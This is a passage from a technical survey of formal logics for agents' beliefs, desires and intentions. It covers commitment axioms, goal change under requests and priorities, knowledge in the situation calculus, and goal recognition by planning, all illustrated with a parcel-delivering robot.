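Bratman had let habit determine how long an agent should keep an intention. Rao and Georgeff wrote three possible rules as axioms, each for a different type of agent. In these axioms, "q U r" means q stays true until r becomes true, or forever if r never does.

Blind commitment:

INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable[INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U BEL p]

Single-minded commitment:

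INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable[INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U (BEL p ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p))]

Open-minded commitment:

INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable[INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U (BEL p ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p))]

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also drop the intention when it no longer believes that success is an option, and an open-minded agent may also drop it when success is no longer one of its goals.

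Let p be "the parcel is in B", and suppose the robot is holding the parcel in A when the door locks.

| What happens next | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is sure that someone could still unlock the door | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention |
| The robot sees evidence that the door will never open again | Keeps the intention and refuses to believe the evidence | Drops the intention | Drops the intention |
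| The owner says that the parcel can stay in A | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention | May drop the intention |

The refusal in the second row follows from AI1 and AI2. An agent that intends p must believe that p is an option, so a robot that cannot give up the intention cannot accept that the door is shut for good. Rao and Georgeff described a blindly committed agent the same way, as one that denies any change of belief or desire that conflicts with the commitment. The open-minded robot drops the intention in that row because, by AI1, it loses the goal when it stops believing that delivery is possible.

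Suppose a robot in Rao and Georgeff's logic is unsure whether the door is shut for good. In one of its belief-accessible worlds, no path leads to the parcel's being in B, so it no longer believes that delivery is an option and has to drop the intention. A fanatically committed robot in Cohen and Levesque's logic would keep its goal, because it does not believe that the parcel will never be in B. Rao and Georgeff equated fanatical commitment with single-minded commitment in an agent whose beliefs are true, but the two differ whenever the robot is unsure. People often intend things they are not certain they can do. Rao and Georgeff later described a family of twelve BDI systems, including one based on "weak realism", which requires only that the agent not believe failure is inevitable.

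Theorem 1 states when agents of each type come to believe that they have succeeded. For a blindly committed agent it is:

INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable ◇BEL p

The proof starts from the axiom of blind commitment, under which the agent, on every path, either keeps its intention forever or keeps it until it believes p. AI8 rules out keeping it forever, so on every path the agent eventually believes p. The same conclusion holds for the single-minded agent if it also goes on believing p to be an option until it believes p, and for the open-minded agent if it also keeps p as a goal until then.

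Theorem 2 adds the axiom BEL p → p, which makes all the agent's beliefs true. Under the same conditions as before, agents of all three types then achieve p, instead of only believing that they have. Rao and Georgeff admitted that real agents would find this axiom hard to satisfy because it covers beliefs about the future, and proposed limiting it to beliefs about the present or about basic actions.

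If the door locks for good, Theorem 1 implies that the blindly committed robot will eventually believe, falsely, that the parcel is in B. If its beliefs must also be true, Theorem 2 implies that the parcel reaches B on every path. So no robot can satisfy all these axioms and have this intention in a building where the door might lock for good. A designer cannot enforce the axioms by programming the robot alone, because they also constrain the building.

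Rao and Georgeff saw a related weakness in their own results, which hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, because the proofs do not use AI3. This is close to Singh's complaint about Cohen and Levesque. The extra conditions for single-minded and open-minded agents are also facts about the world that the agent cannot control. Rao and Georgeff then proved a third theorem, for agents that act only intentionally and preserve certain beliefs as they act.

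### Does intending the filling mean intending the pain?

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts. Most people would say that she does not intend the pain, and Bratman's three roles for intention support this judgment. She does not look for ways to make the filling hurt, she is free to take a painkiller, and if the filling doesn't hurt, she will not ask the dentist to try again. Possible-worlds logics have trouble with this case, because if every world where she has the filling includes pain, so does every world in any set of them used to represent her intention.

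In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the patient's goal-accessible worlds are all belief-accessible. The filling and the pain both happen in each of them, so future pain is one of her goals, and an achievement goal if she believes she is not in pain yet. But it need not be a persistent goal, which she could drop only after coming to believe that the pain had come or that it never would. If the dentist mentions a new anaesthetic at noon, she will start to choose futures without pain, and so drop the goal, before she believes either. She therefore never had a persistent goal of being in pain, and she did not intend it.

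Under this solution, what she intends in the morning depends on what she learns at noon. Rao and Georgeff objected that it gives the wrong answer for a patient who always believes that fillings hurt. Nothing ever leads her to drop the goal of pain, so the argument that she does not intend the pain fails. Creel and colleagues, whose definitions inherit this solution, concede that it works "for the wrong reasons".

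Rao and Georgeff's solution does not depend on time. Every belief-accessible world must have a goal-accessible sub-world, but there can be additional goal-accessible worlds that are not sub-worlds of anything the agent believes possible. Suppose g₁ is a sub-world of the patient's one belief-accessible world, with a filling and pain, and g₂ is an additional world with a filling and no pain. The filling happens in both, so it is a goal. The pain occurs only in g₁, so it is not. The same construction works for intentions. These formulas can therefore all be true together:

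GOAL(filling) ∧ BEL(inevitable □(filling → pain)) ∧ ¬GOAL(pain)

This remains possible even if she will hold the belief on every future path. She can still use the belief in her planning, for example by bringing a strong painkiller. The construction also removes the goal of grey walls, since the robot can have a goal-accessible world where the walls are another colour.

The proof shows only that a patient can intend the filling without intending the pain. In other models of the same logic, every goal-accessible world contains pain, so the pain is one of her goals. The axioms don't determine which model describes a given patient. Someone has to decide that g₂ is among her goal-accessible worlds, presumably because they already know she doesn't want the pain.

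Both logics still make the agent intend some side effects. K applies to goals and intentions, so if the patient intends to have the filling and also intends that fillings hurt, she intends the pain. Logical omniscience carries over to intention, so she intends every logical truth and everything that follows logically from what she intends. The solution therefore works only for connections that the agent believes in. If a designer wrote "fillings hurt" as an axiom of the logic instead of as one of the patient's beliefs, it would be true in g₂ as well, and she would intend the pain.

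Rao and Georgeff noted that one could reduce the problem by giving up K and necessitation for all three attitudes and using a different semantics. Meyer and colleagues describe such a logic, which replaces the accessibility relation for preference. Its drawback is that an agent can prefer "a filling and a check-up" without preferring a filling.

### Do the worlds correspond to anything in a program?

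The logics are also hard to apply to a running program, which has variables, databases and stacks but no set of infinite time trees. It is unclear which part of the program we should inspect to find out whether it intends p. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged that theory and implementation had proceeded in parallel "with little or no connection between them". They reported that many system builders saw little practical use in logics that had no complete set of axioms and were not efficiently computable.

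They replied first that a program needs three kinds of stored information, whatever we call them. Their example was a system for managing air traffic. It can sense the wind only at some times and places, so it has to store what it has learned as beliefs. It also has to store information about its objectives, as desires. Since the wind can change while the system is calculating or while the aircraft are flying, it can neither recalculate everything at each step nor follow one plan regardless. It therefore has to store its current choice as an intention and revise it only after significant changes. This is Bratman's argument about the time and effort that reconsideration takes, applied to a computer.

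Rao and Georgeff then described a program that repeats a cycle. It reads new events, generates options, chooses some of them, adds these to its intentions, and performs a basic action if it intends one. It then takes in any new external events and drops the desires and intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible. They said this cycle faithfully captures the theory but cannot be run as it stands. The program would have to work out all the consequences of the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and no procedure can do that in general. Even where a theorem prover could find an answer, there would be no limit on how long it took.

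The programs that people actually used were simpler. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Amy Lansky had described in 1986, before the logic existed, was one of the first. In the simplified version that Rao and Georgeff present:

- beliefs are a list of simple facts about the present and their negations, with no "or" and no "if";
- the designer writes plans in advance, each with a triggering event, a precondition, and a body of actions and subgoals;
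- an intention is a stack of plans that the program has started, with the plan for each subgoal on top of the plan that called for it.

Such a robot cannot store the belief that the parcel is in A or B without storing which one. It also has no time trees. Rao and Georgeff argued that the stack efficiently represents the paths in the intention-accessible worlds, since the program generates each part of a path only when it needs it. Their interpretation connects the stack to the logic, but it does not prove that the program obeys the axioms.

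Their air-traffic system, OASIS, shows both the value of the vocabulary and the gap between the logic and the program. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as ordering the arrivals and modelling the wind, up to seventy or eighty in all. By 1995 it was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. The agent that ordered the arrivals was single-minded. It kept to a schedule until it believed all the aircraft had landed in that order, or no longer believed the next one could arrive on time. A strict decision theorist would have recalculated the schedule after every change in the wind. The logical description gave each aircraft agent one belief-accessible world for every possible wind speed and branches for all the paths it could fly, while the program gave it only current beliefs and a set of plans for the most fuel-efficient paths.

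Rao and Georgeff also reported that replacing FORTRAN rules with plans in an air combat simulation cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. This is good evidence for programming with beliefs and plans, but it has little bearing on whether the axioms describe the resulting program.

In 1996 Rao tried to close the gap from the other side. Instead of implementing the logic, he took the existing programs and gave them an exact description as a programming language, AgentSpeak(L). A plan for the parcel robot might look like this:

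+!parcel(B) : parcel(A) ← !robot(A); pickup; !robot(B); putdown

The part before the colon is the trigger, a new goal of getting the parcel to B. The precondition comes next, and the steps follow the arrow. An exclamation mark before a step marks it as a subgoal, which needs another plan. Researchers could now define belief and intention in terms of what the program stores. The robot believes p if p follows from its list of facts, and intends p if the goal of achieving p is in one of its stacks.

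With these definitions, one can ask which axioms an AgentSpeak program satisfies, and the answer is not always what the logic would suggest. For example, if the only plan for getting to B requires an open door, and the door is locked when the robot reaches that step, the program may discard the whole intention, even if somebody is about to unlock the door. A single-minded agent would keep it. Meyer and colleagues report that Koen Hindriks and colleagues found a similar result for another language, called GOAL. It matched Cohen and Levesque's logic almost perfectly, but it could not express the persistence of intentions, which was the main thing Cohen and Levesque had added to belief and goals.

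KARO, a logic that Meyer and colleagues also describe, handles persistence without referring to an endless future. The agent has an agenda, a set of actions it is committed to, and special actions for adding to and removing from it. An agent cannot remove an action from its agenda while it intends that action for some purpose. A programmer can check this by looking at the agenda, whereas checking the persistence of a goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense would require following the agent's whole future.

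Rao and Georgeff answered the complaint about computability in 1998 by publishing complete sets of axioms for a family of BDI logics, and procedures that decide whether any formula is valid. These logics are propositional, so they lack the 1991 logic's "for all" and "there exists". To test a formula, the procedure systematically tries to build a model in which it is false, and the formula is valid if every attempt fails. This can take exponential time, but adding belief, desire and intention does not make the worst case harder than it already was for the underlying logic of branching time. A designer can use such a procedure to check whether a specification is consistent before building anything, but not to determine which worlds are accessible to a program that is already running.

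In 2000, Michael Wooldridge made it the central requirement that a logic of agents be computationally grounded, meaning that one can derive its models from the states of a program. Joseph Halpern and others had already developed a semantics of this kind for knowledge in networks of computers. In this semantics, two states of the whole system are indistinguishable to an agent if the agent's internal state is the same in both. The agent knows p if p is true in every state that it cannot distinguish from the actual one.

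This definition applies to the parcel robot with the five-line policy. When the robot is in B, empty-handed and with no parcel in view, the whole system can be in either of two states, one with the door open and one with it shut. The parcel is in A in both. So the robot knows that the parcel is in A but does not know whether the door is open, although neither fact appears in its program. The definition derives the accessibility relation from the machine itself, whereas Hintikka's semantics took it as given.

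Goals are harder to ground in this way. An agent's internal state limits which states of the world are compatible with it, but does not determine which of them the agent wants. In 2005 Kaile Su and colleagues proposed a grounded BDI model that represents beliefs, desires and intentions as sets of runs, meaning possible histories of the program and its surroundings. For a STRIPS planner, the desired runs could be those that end with the goal formula true. The five-line policy contains no such formula, so whoever describes the robot has to choose the desired runs from its behaviour alone.

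## How beliefs and goals persist when the agent acts, 1991 to 2010

The frame problem also arises for facts about the agent's mind. Suppose the parcel robot is in A, intends to deliver the parcel to B, and picks it up. Successor state axioms determine where the parcel is and whether the gripper is full, but not whether the robot still believes that it can reach B or still intends to go there. The axioms K, D, 4 and 5 do not help, because they only relate beliefs the agent holds at the same moment. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the belief-accessible worlds can change from moment to moment, and AI7 requires only that the robot believe the action has occurred. The logic therefore allows picking up the parcel to make the robot forget that the door is open.

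### The belief that Theorem 3 needs

Rao and Georgeff's first theorem covered a single-minded agent only if it kept believing that success was an option until it believed it had succeeded. To replace this condition with one about how the agent acts, they defined an agent as preserving a belief ψ over an intentional action x if it intends to do x and, whenever it believes that ψ will hold after x, it believes ψ after x. By Theorem 3, a single-minded agent that intends p will eventually believe p if it intends some basic action at every moment and preserves, over each of these actions, its belief that p can still come about. If its beliefs are also true, it will achieve p.

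The robot intends to deliver the parcel, so by AI2 and AI1 it believes that delivery is an option. By preservation, it still believes this after the pickup, after the trip to B, and so on. It therefore meets the condition in the first theorem, and the same conclusion follows.

But this proof assumes preservation, which nothing in the logic establishes. Rao and Georgeff thought preservation was reasonable to expect "in a world free of surprises". If the robot picks up the parcel, turns round and finds the doorway bricked up, it stops believing that delivery is an option, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't apply to a robot that drops the belief for no reason. Distinguishing the two robots requires a rule for how each action affects an agent's beliefs.

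### Knowledge as a fluent

Two years later, Scherl and Levesque (1993), in *The Frame Problem And Knowledge-Producing Actions*, supplied such a rule for knowledge by extending Reiter's successor state axioms. They published a longer version in 2003. They built on an idea of Robert Moore's, which was to use the situations of the situation calculus as possible worlds. Let K(s′, s) mean that in situation s, as far as the robot knows, it could be in s′. The robot knows p in s if p is true in every such s′:

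Knows(p, s) ≡ ∀s′ [K(s′, s) → p(s′)]

So far this is Hintikka's definition with situations for worlds. Scherl and Levesque's step was to treat K as one more fluent, which actions change and which therefore needs its own successor state axiom. Petrick and Levesque (2002), in *Knowledge Equivalence in Combined Action Theories*, write the axiom with one clause for each sensing action. If the parcel robot has a single sensing action, checkdoor, which tells it whether the door is open, the axiom is:

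K(s″, result(a, s)) ≡ ∃s′ [s″ = result(a, s′) ∧ K(s′, s) ∧ (a = checkdoor → (DoorOpen(s′) ≡ DoorOpen(s)))]

After an action, the situations the robot considers possible are the results of performing that action in each situation it considered possible before. If the action was checkdoor, only the results where the door is as it is in the actual situation remain possible.

Suppose the robot and the parcel are both in A, the robot is holding nothing, and its camera is too poor to show whether the door is open. The door is open, but the robot considers two situations possible, the actual one and one in which the door is shut.

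| Action | First situation (the actual one) | Second situation | What the robot knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | door open, gripper empty | door shut, gripper empty | The parcel is in A |
| pickup | door open, holding the parcel | door shut, holding the parcel | The parcel is in A and the robot is holding it |
| checkdoor | door open, holding the parcel | removed | The same, and the door is open |

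Picking up the parcel is an ordinary action, so the last clause of the axiom has no effect and both situations remain possible for the robot. The robot comes to know that it is holding the parcel, because that is now true in both, but it learns nothing about the door. Checking the door changes nothing in the rooms, but it rules out the second situation, so the robot then knows the state of the door.

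Scherl and Levesque describe memory as a side-effect of their specification, and the axiom shows why. Suppose the robot knows p, and action a does not make p false in any situation it considers possible. Every situation it considers possible after a results from doing a in one of those earlier situations, so p is true in all of them. The robot therefore still knows p, without a separate frame axiom for that knowledge.

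A similar argument shows that the robot doesn't learn too much. If it doesn't know p, then p is false in some situation s′ that it considers possible. An ordinary action a removes no situations, so unless a makes p true in s′, the robot still considers a situation possible where p is false, and still doesn't know p. Checking the door removes only the situations that differ from the actual one in whether the door is open. If the robot also doesn't know whether the parcel contains a letter, it still won't know after checking, provided that the parcel contains a letter in some of the situations with an open door and not in others.

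Neither argument implies that knowledge always persists, and Lakemeyer and Levesque's *AOL* gives an example where it rightly does not. A robot is six units from a wall, and its sonar tells it only whether the wall is close, meaning less than ten units away. After reading the sonar, the robot knows that the wall is close. If it moves one unit towards the wall, it still knows this. If it instead moves one unit away, the wall is still close, at seven units, but the robot no longer knows it, because the sonar reading did not rule out that it started nine units away and is now at ten. The robot can also work out before using the sonar that it will know afterwards whether the wall is close, which it needs to do to plan a sonar reading.

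Versions of the axiom with preconditions also require that a be possible in s′, so an agent can learn from acting. For example, a robot that has just gone from A to B knows that the door was open when it set off, since it could not have gone otherwise.

### What the robot has to know already

The axiom determines the robot's new knowledge by applying the action's real effects to every situation the robot considers possible, which assumes that the robot knows those effects. The usual successor state axioms hold in all situations, including those the robot considers possible, so the robot knows all of these axioms. If the door has a spring and the designer includes it in the axiom for DoorOpen, the robot knows about the spring. These axioms therefore cannot describe a robot that goes through a sprung door and mistakenly expects to find it open on the way back. In Lakemeyer and Levesque's logic,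 the designer states how actions work in the actual world and then separately states that the robot knows this.

The robot also knows which actions have taken place, because every situation it considers possible has the same history as the actual one. If somebody in A swaps the parcel for an identical box while the robot is in B, the logic implies that the robot knows about the swap, which is implausible because the robot can see only the room it is in.

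Using the axiom for beliefs, which can be false, causes another problem. Suppose the robot is certain that the door is open, and checkdoor shows that it is shut. The door is open in every situation the robot considered possible, so the axiom removes them all. The robot then believes every statement, and no later action can bring a situation back.

Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, repaired this in 2000 by ranking situations by plausibility. The agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible situations that remain. If a sensor reading eliminates those, it believes whatever is true in the next most plausible ones, and it believes that it was mistaken before, not that the world has changed. In their example, the lights in two rooms are both on, and an agent in room 2 thinks that it is in room 1 and that the light there is off. Its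 light sensor detects light, so it concludes that the light in room 1 is on. This is true, but the sensor was measuring the light in room 2. A second sensor then shows that the agent is in room 2, and it stops having any opinion about the light in room 1. The designer has to supply the ranking, and the agent still ends up believing everything if no remaining situation fits what it senses.

These methods also require a lot of computation. Petrick and Levesque point out that n atomic facts can yield 2ⁿ distinguishable situations, and a program might have to check them all to find out whether the agent knows something. They compare this with a method by Robert Demolombe and Maria del Pilar Pozos Parra that needs less computation. It stores two ordinary fluents for each fact, one for knowing that it is true and one for knowing that it is false. Petrick and Levesque proved that, for certain kinds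 of theory, both methods give the same answers about which individual facts the agent knows after any sequence of actions. The two-fluent method limits what the designer can represent directly, since it has no fluent for knowing that the parcel is in A or B without knowing which.

### Goals on request

In 2005, Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, in *Goal Change*, applied the same construction to goals. They introduced a relation W, where W(s′, s) means that in s′ the agent has everything it wants in s. Such an s′ may be far in the future. The agent has ψ as a goal if ψ is true of every path that starts in a situation it considers possible now and ends in one of these wanted futures. The successor state axiom for W has Reiter's usual form:

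W(s′, result(a, s)) ≡ W⁺(a, s′, s) ∨ (W(s′, s) ∧ ¬W⁻(a, s′, s))

W⁻ gives the conditions under which an action removes a future from those the agent wants, and W⁺ gives the conditions under which an action adds one. Only requests and their cancellations do either. A request for ψ has no effect if the agent already has the goal that ψ be false. Otherwise, it removes the futures in which ψ is false. Cancelling a request restores the futures it removed, except those that a later request would have removed anyway.

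Three results follow. An agent that receives a request for ψ and has no conflicting goal adopts ψ. It keeps the goal through any action other than a cancellation, provided it knows that the action does not turn ψ from true to false. This condition is needed for goals such as "my very next action is to fetch coffee", which cannot persist after that action. If someone makes a request and later cancels it, with no other requests or cancellations in between, the agent's goals return to what they were, as long as the passage of time does not affect them.

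The third result is about what Shapiro and colleagues call an agent's "only goal", a statement that is true in all the futures the agent wants and in no others. They needed it because their ordinary goals, like beliefs, are closed under logical consequence. An agent that wants to be holding a bomb and wants the bomb to be defused therefore also has the goal of holding the bomb, which would be unwise to pursue on its own.

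Consider the parcel robot in A, with the parcel beside it, unsure whether the door works. Nobody else will move the parcel. Before the robot leaves the room, three people make requests:

- the owner asks that the parcel be in B at closing time;
- the guard asks the robot to stay in A until after closing time;
- the technician asks the robot to be at the charger in B at closing time.

The robot adopts the owner's request. It cannot deliver the parcel without leaving A, so it leaves A in every future it now wants. Leaving A is therefore one of its goals by the definition, and it refuses the guard's request. It accepts the technician's request, which is compatible with delivery.

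If the owner now cancels, the robot still has the goal of charging, and the guard's request has no effect. Shapiro and colleagues describe cancellation as restoring W to what it would have been if the request had never happened. That does not happen here, because without the owner's request the robot would have agreed to stay in A and refused to charge. This example does not contradict their theorem about cancellation only because the theorem excludes other requests between a request and its cancellation. They themselves note that each cancellation must also correspond to a single earlier request, and they left the handling of more important requesters to future work.

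The result is worse if the owner does not cancel but the robot learns that the door is permanently jammed. W still contains only futures in which the robot delivers the parcel, and none of them starts from a situation it considers possible. No futures remain, so every statement is trivially true of all of them, and the robot has every statement as a goal. Under single-minded commitment, it would have dropped the delivery.

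### Impossible goals that come back

Shapiro and Brewka changed this in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* (2007). They started from a revised version of the framework, which records each request and the futures it rules out, and deletes the entry if the request is cancelled. (By their axiom, if two people have made the same request, either one can cancel it for both.) They then separated the recorded requests from the agent's goals. The agent goes through the requests in order of priority, starting with the most important, and adds each one to its goals if, according to its beliefs, there is still a future that satisfies it together with those already chosen. Otherwise the request stays on record but does not become a goal.

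Suppose the owner has the highest priority, then the guard, then the technician. The same three requests now lead to this:

| Event | The robot's goals | On record but not a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The owner requests delivery | deliver | |
| The guard asks the robot to stay in A | deliver | stay |
| The technician asks it to charge in B | deliver, charge | stay |
| The robot comes to believe that the door is jammed for good | stay | deliver, charge |
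| It finds that it was wrong and the door works | deliver, charge | stay |
| The owner cancels | stay | charge |

Shapiro and Brewka proved that the agent's goals are always consistent, that it never has a goal it believes is impossible to achieve, and that it adopts a new request if the request has the highest priority and is compatible with its beliefs. They check the goals together as well as individually, because an agent may be able to satisfy each of several requests but not all of them at once.

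Shapiro and Brewka proved no theorem about goals coming back, although this was their main novelty. The goal comes back in the fifth row because the robot was unsure about the door when the requests arrived. The record lists only futures of situations that the agent considered possible at the time of the request. If the robot had been certain then that the door was jammed, and later found that it worked, the owner's request would not have ruled out any of the newly possible futures, and the robot would have no goal of delivering the parcel. Shapiro and Brewka also only sketched how to make an agent drop a goal once it believes it has achieved it.

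### Goals in order of priority

Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, gave each level of priority its own accessibility relation, with level 0 the highest. Each relation picks out the paths on which the goal at its level is satisfied, whether or not the agent thinks those paths can happen, so a goal does not depend on what the agent knew when adopting it. Because paths are infinite, the logic can express goals such as keeping the door shut forever.

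The goals that the agent actually pursues are found by filtering the paths that begin in a situation it considers possible. The filter keeps only the paths that satisfy the goal at level 0, then those that also satisfy the goal at level 1, and so on. It skips any level that would leave no paths, and the goal at that level is inactive but stays in the list. The agent adds a goal with the action adopt, which moves the goals already at that level and below down by one, and removes a goal with the action drop. Every other action moves the agent one step along its paths and discards the paths on which it would have done something else.

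For the parcel robot, with delivery at level 0, staying at level 1 and charging at level 2, this selects the same goals as the third row of the table. If somebody then takes the parcel out of the building for good, delivery becomes impossible, staying becomes active, and charging becomes inactive. Khan and Lespérance's example has the same structure. An agent's goals, in order of priority, are to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, and it believes that a PhD is incompatible with the other two. It pursues wealth and happiness until it goes bankrupt, then pursues the PhD and gives up on happiness.

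Khan and Lespérance criticised Shapiro and Brewka for allowing ties. If the guard and the technician had the same priority, the logic would not determine which of them the robot obeyed once the owner had cancelled, and an action unrelated to either could change the answer. Khan and Lespérance avoid this by allowing only one goal at each priority level, but this means somebody has to rank every pair of goals.

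They also proved that an active goal persists under certain conditions. Roughly, if the robot is pursuing delivery and knows it has not yet delivered the parcel, it will still be pursuing delivery after its next action unless that action drops a goal, adopts one at the same or a higher level, or leaves delivery incompatible with the more important goals it is pursuing. For agents that work this way, persistence under these conditions is a theorem, whereas Rao and Georgeff had to assume persistence as an axiom of commitment.

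But the charging goal shows how weak this persistence is. The robot gives up charging when the parcel disappears, although charging is still possible and nobody has told it to stop. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that their agent's goals are less persistent than Bratman's intentions. The agent works out the best set of goals again after every action, however much effort this takes. They call it idealised and suggest that a later version might reconsider only under certain conditions.

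## Inferring goals from observed actions, 1986 to 2018

Khan and Lespérance's logic takes a ranked list of goals given to a robot and determines which of them the robot pursues. An observer who sees only the robot's actions has the opposite problem of inferring its goal from them. Researchers call this plan recognition, or goal recognition if they want only the goal and not the rest of the plan.

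In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen treated plan recognition as deduction from a plan library, a list of the things an agent might be doing and the steps each involves. They used circumscription, McCarthy's method for keeping exceptions to a minimum, to assume that the library was complete. Suppose the parcel robot's library contains delivering the parcel, weighing it and charging the battery, and only the first two include picking up the parcel. An observer who sees the robot pick up the parcel can then deduce that it is either delivering or weighing it, and can draw further conclusions from that without guessing which.

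The drawback is that somebody has to write down the plans as well as the actions. A robot whose goals are to deliver the parcel and to charge may combine the two errands in a way that neither plan in the library describes.

### Recognising goals with a planner

In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with a planner. Their observer has a STRIPS model (fluents, an initial state and operators), a list of candidate goals, and a sequence of observed actions, which may have gaps. Each action has a cost, normally 1. A candidate goal explains the observations if at least one of its lowest-cost plans contains the observed actions in order.

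In one of their examples, an agent takes apart a tower of six lettered blocks to build one that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray" from top to bottom. The observer sees it lift T off A, later lift R off E, and later still pick T up from the table. "Year" has no T, and in "yeast" T is the bottom block, so it can stay on the table. Only the cheapest plans for "tray" include picking T up again, so "tray" is the only goal left. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner 2016, written in 2009) also shows how to translate plan libraries into STRIPS, so that the new method covers the older one based on those libraries.

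This definition assumes that the agent never wastes an action. The original STRIPS program's plan for turning on the light had the robot climb onto the box and off again needlessly. No optimal plan for that goal includes those steps, so an observer using the 2009 method would have ruled out the robot's actual goal.

The next year, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilities. For each candidate goal G and observation sequence O, the observer computes two costs. The first, c(G, O), is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes the observations, and the second, c(G, not O), is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not. The evidence depends on the difference between them:

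Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

An ordinary planner can find both costs after a small change to the operators. For each observed action, the observer adds a fluent that becomes true when the agent performs that action after all the earlier observed ones. A plan includes the observations in order exactly when the last of these fluents is true at the end. The observer runs the planner twice for each candidate goal, adding that fluent to the goal in one run and its negation in the other.

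Ramírez and Geffner then assumed that the probability of a course of action falls exponentially with its cost:

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β Δ(G, O))

The two probabilities add up to 1, so:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G, O)))

The constant β measures how strongly the agent prefers more efficient plans. If β is close to 0, the observations are about 50 per cent likely under every goal, so they barely help identify the agent's goal. Bayes' rule multiplies each likelihood by the goal's prior probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

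Suppose the parcel robot now works in a building with six rooms, A to F, arranged in a ring with a door between neighbouring rooms. It starts in A, holding the parcel, and the observer sees it carry the parcel into B. The costs below include putting the parcel down, and β is 1.

| Candidate goal | Cost with the observed move | Cost without it | Δ | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel in C | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.88 |
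| Parcel in D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Parcel in E | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0.12 |

If C and E are the only candidates and have equal priors, their posterior probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. With D as a third candidate, the probabilities are about 0.59 for C, 0.33 for D and 0.08 for E. The 2009 method would have ruled out E and treated C and D as equally good explanations. The probabilistic method gives C a higher probability than D because a robot going to D could just as well have set off the other way.

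The formula considers only the lowest-cost plan that includes the observations and the lowest-cost plan that does not. Ramírez and Geffner point out that if a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one includes the observations, the formula gives the observations a likelihood of one half, although one quarter would be more accurate. They consider the approximation reasonable when lower-cost plans are much more likely than higher-cost ones and the best plans with and without the observations are unique or differ in cost.

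### How well the planners did

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2009 method on 2,447 problems from four domains: spelling words with blocks, navigating a network of rooms, moving through a grid with locked cells, and delivering packages. For each problem they chose a hidden goal, computed an optimal plan for it, and gave the observer between 10 and 100 per cent of the plan's actions. In the blocks domain, which had about 20 candidate words, an average of 10.3 words remained after the observer saw 10 per cent of the plan (about one action), 2.1 after half the plan, and 1.2 after the whole plan.

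They also tried a shortcut that solves only a relaxed version of each problem, in which actions never delete anything. In the blocks domain, the shortcut was more than 3,000 times faster than the exact method, and its goal sets overlapped with the exact ones by 74 to 94 per cent. The overlap was 93 per cent or more in both navigation domains.

The 2010 tests covered six domains, including a hacker attacking servers, a student moving around a campus and a person preparing a meal. With an optimal planner and at least half of the actions, the method always ranked the hidden goal among the most likely. With 10 per cent of the actions, it did so in 75 to 100 per cent of problems, depending on the domain. The method did much worse on the blocks problems when it used a fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found, because it compares plan costs and poor plans give poor estimates of them.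 With 10 per cent of the actions, it never ranked the hidden word among the most likely, and with all of them it did so in only 73 per cent of problems.

In both sets of tests, the agent's behaviour came from plans in the same STRIPS domain that the observer used, and the hidden goal was always on the observer's list. The results therefore measure how quickly the method narrows down the goals when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for a real hacker or student.

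### Comparing the method with people

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used a similar idea to explain how people recognise goals. They represented the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of their outcomes, and the costs or rewards. An agent in their model usually chooses the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching its goal, but sometimes chooses a worse one. The observer inverts the model:

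P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and were told it was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 partial paths and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked places. In the second, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged which place had been the alien's goal at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien reach its goal by one or more routes and predicted which route it would take from a new starting point.

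Baker and colleagues compared people's judgments with three versions of inverse planning, which differed in the kinds of goals they allowed, and with a simple rule that considered only the last move. The table gives the average correlation of each with people's judgments.

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
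| Goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Final goal with possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because the two agree on most paths. They differ when a wall has a gap in it. If an alien goes around such a wall, people think it less likely to be heading for the place the gap leads to, because an alien going there would have taken the shortcut. People still remember this a few steps later, when the latest moves no longer distinguish between the goals. All three versions of inverse planning can capture this, but the last-move rule cannot.

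No single version of the model did best across all the experiments. When predicting where an alien would go next, people inferred a subgoal if it had repeatedly made the same detour from different starting points. When explaining a path that changed direction, they preferred to infer that the alien had changed its mind. The claim that people infer goals by inverse planning therefore covers a family of models, whose predictions depend heavily on which goals they allow. The experiments also measured the models' agreement with human judgment rather than their accuracy, because the aliens were fictional and had no actual goals.

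### Inverse reinforcement learning

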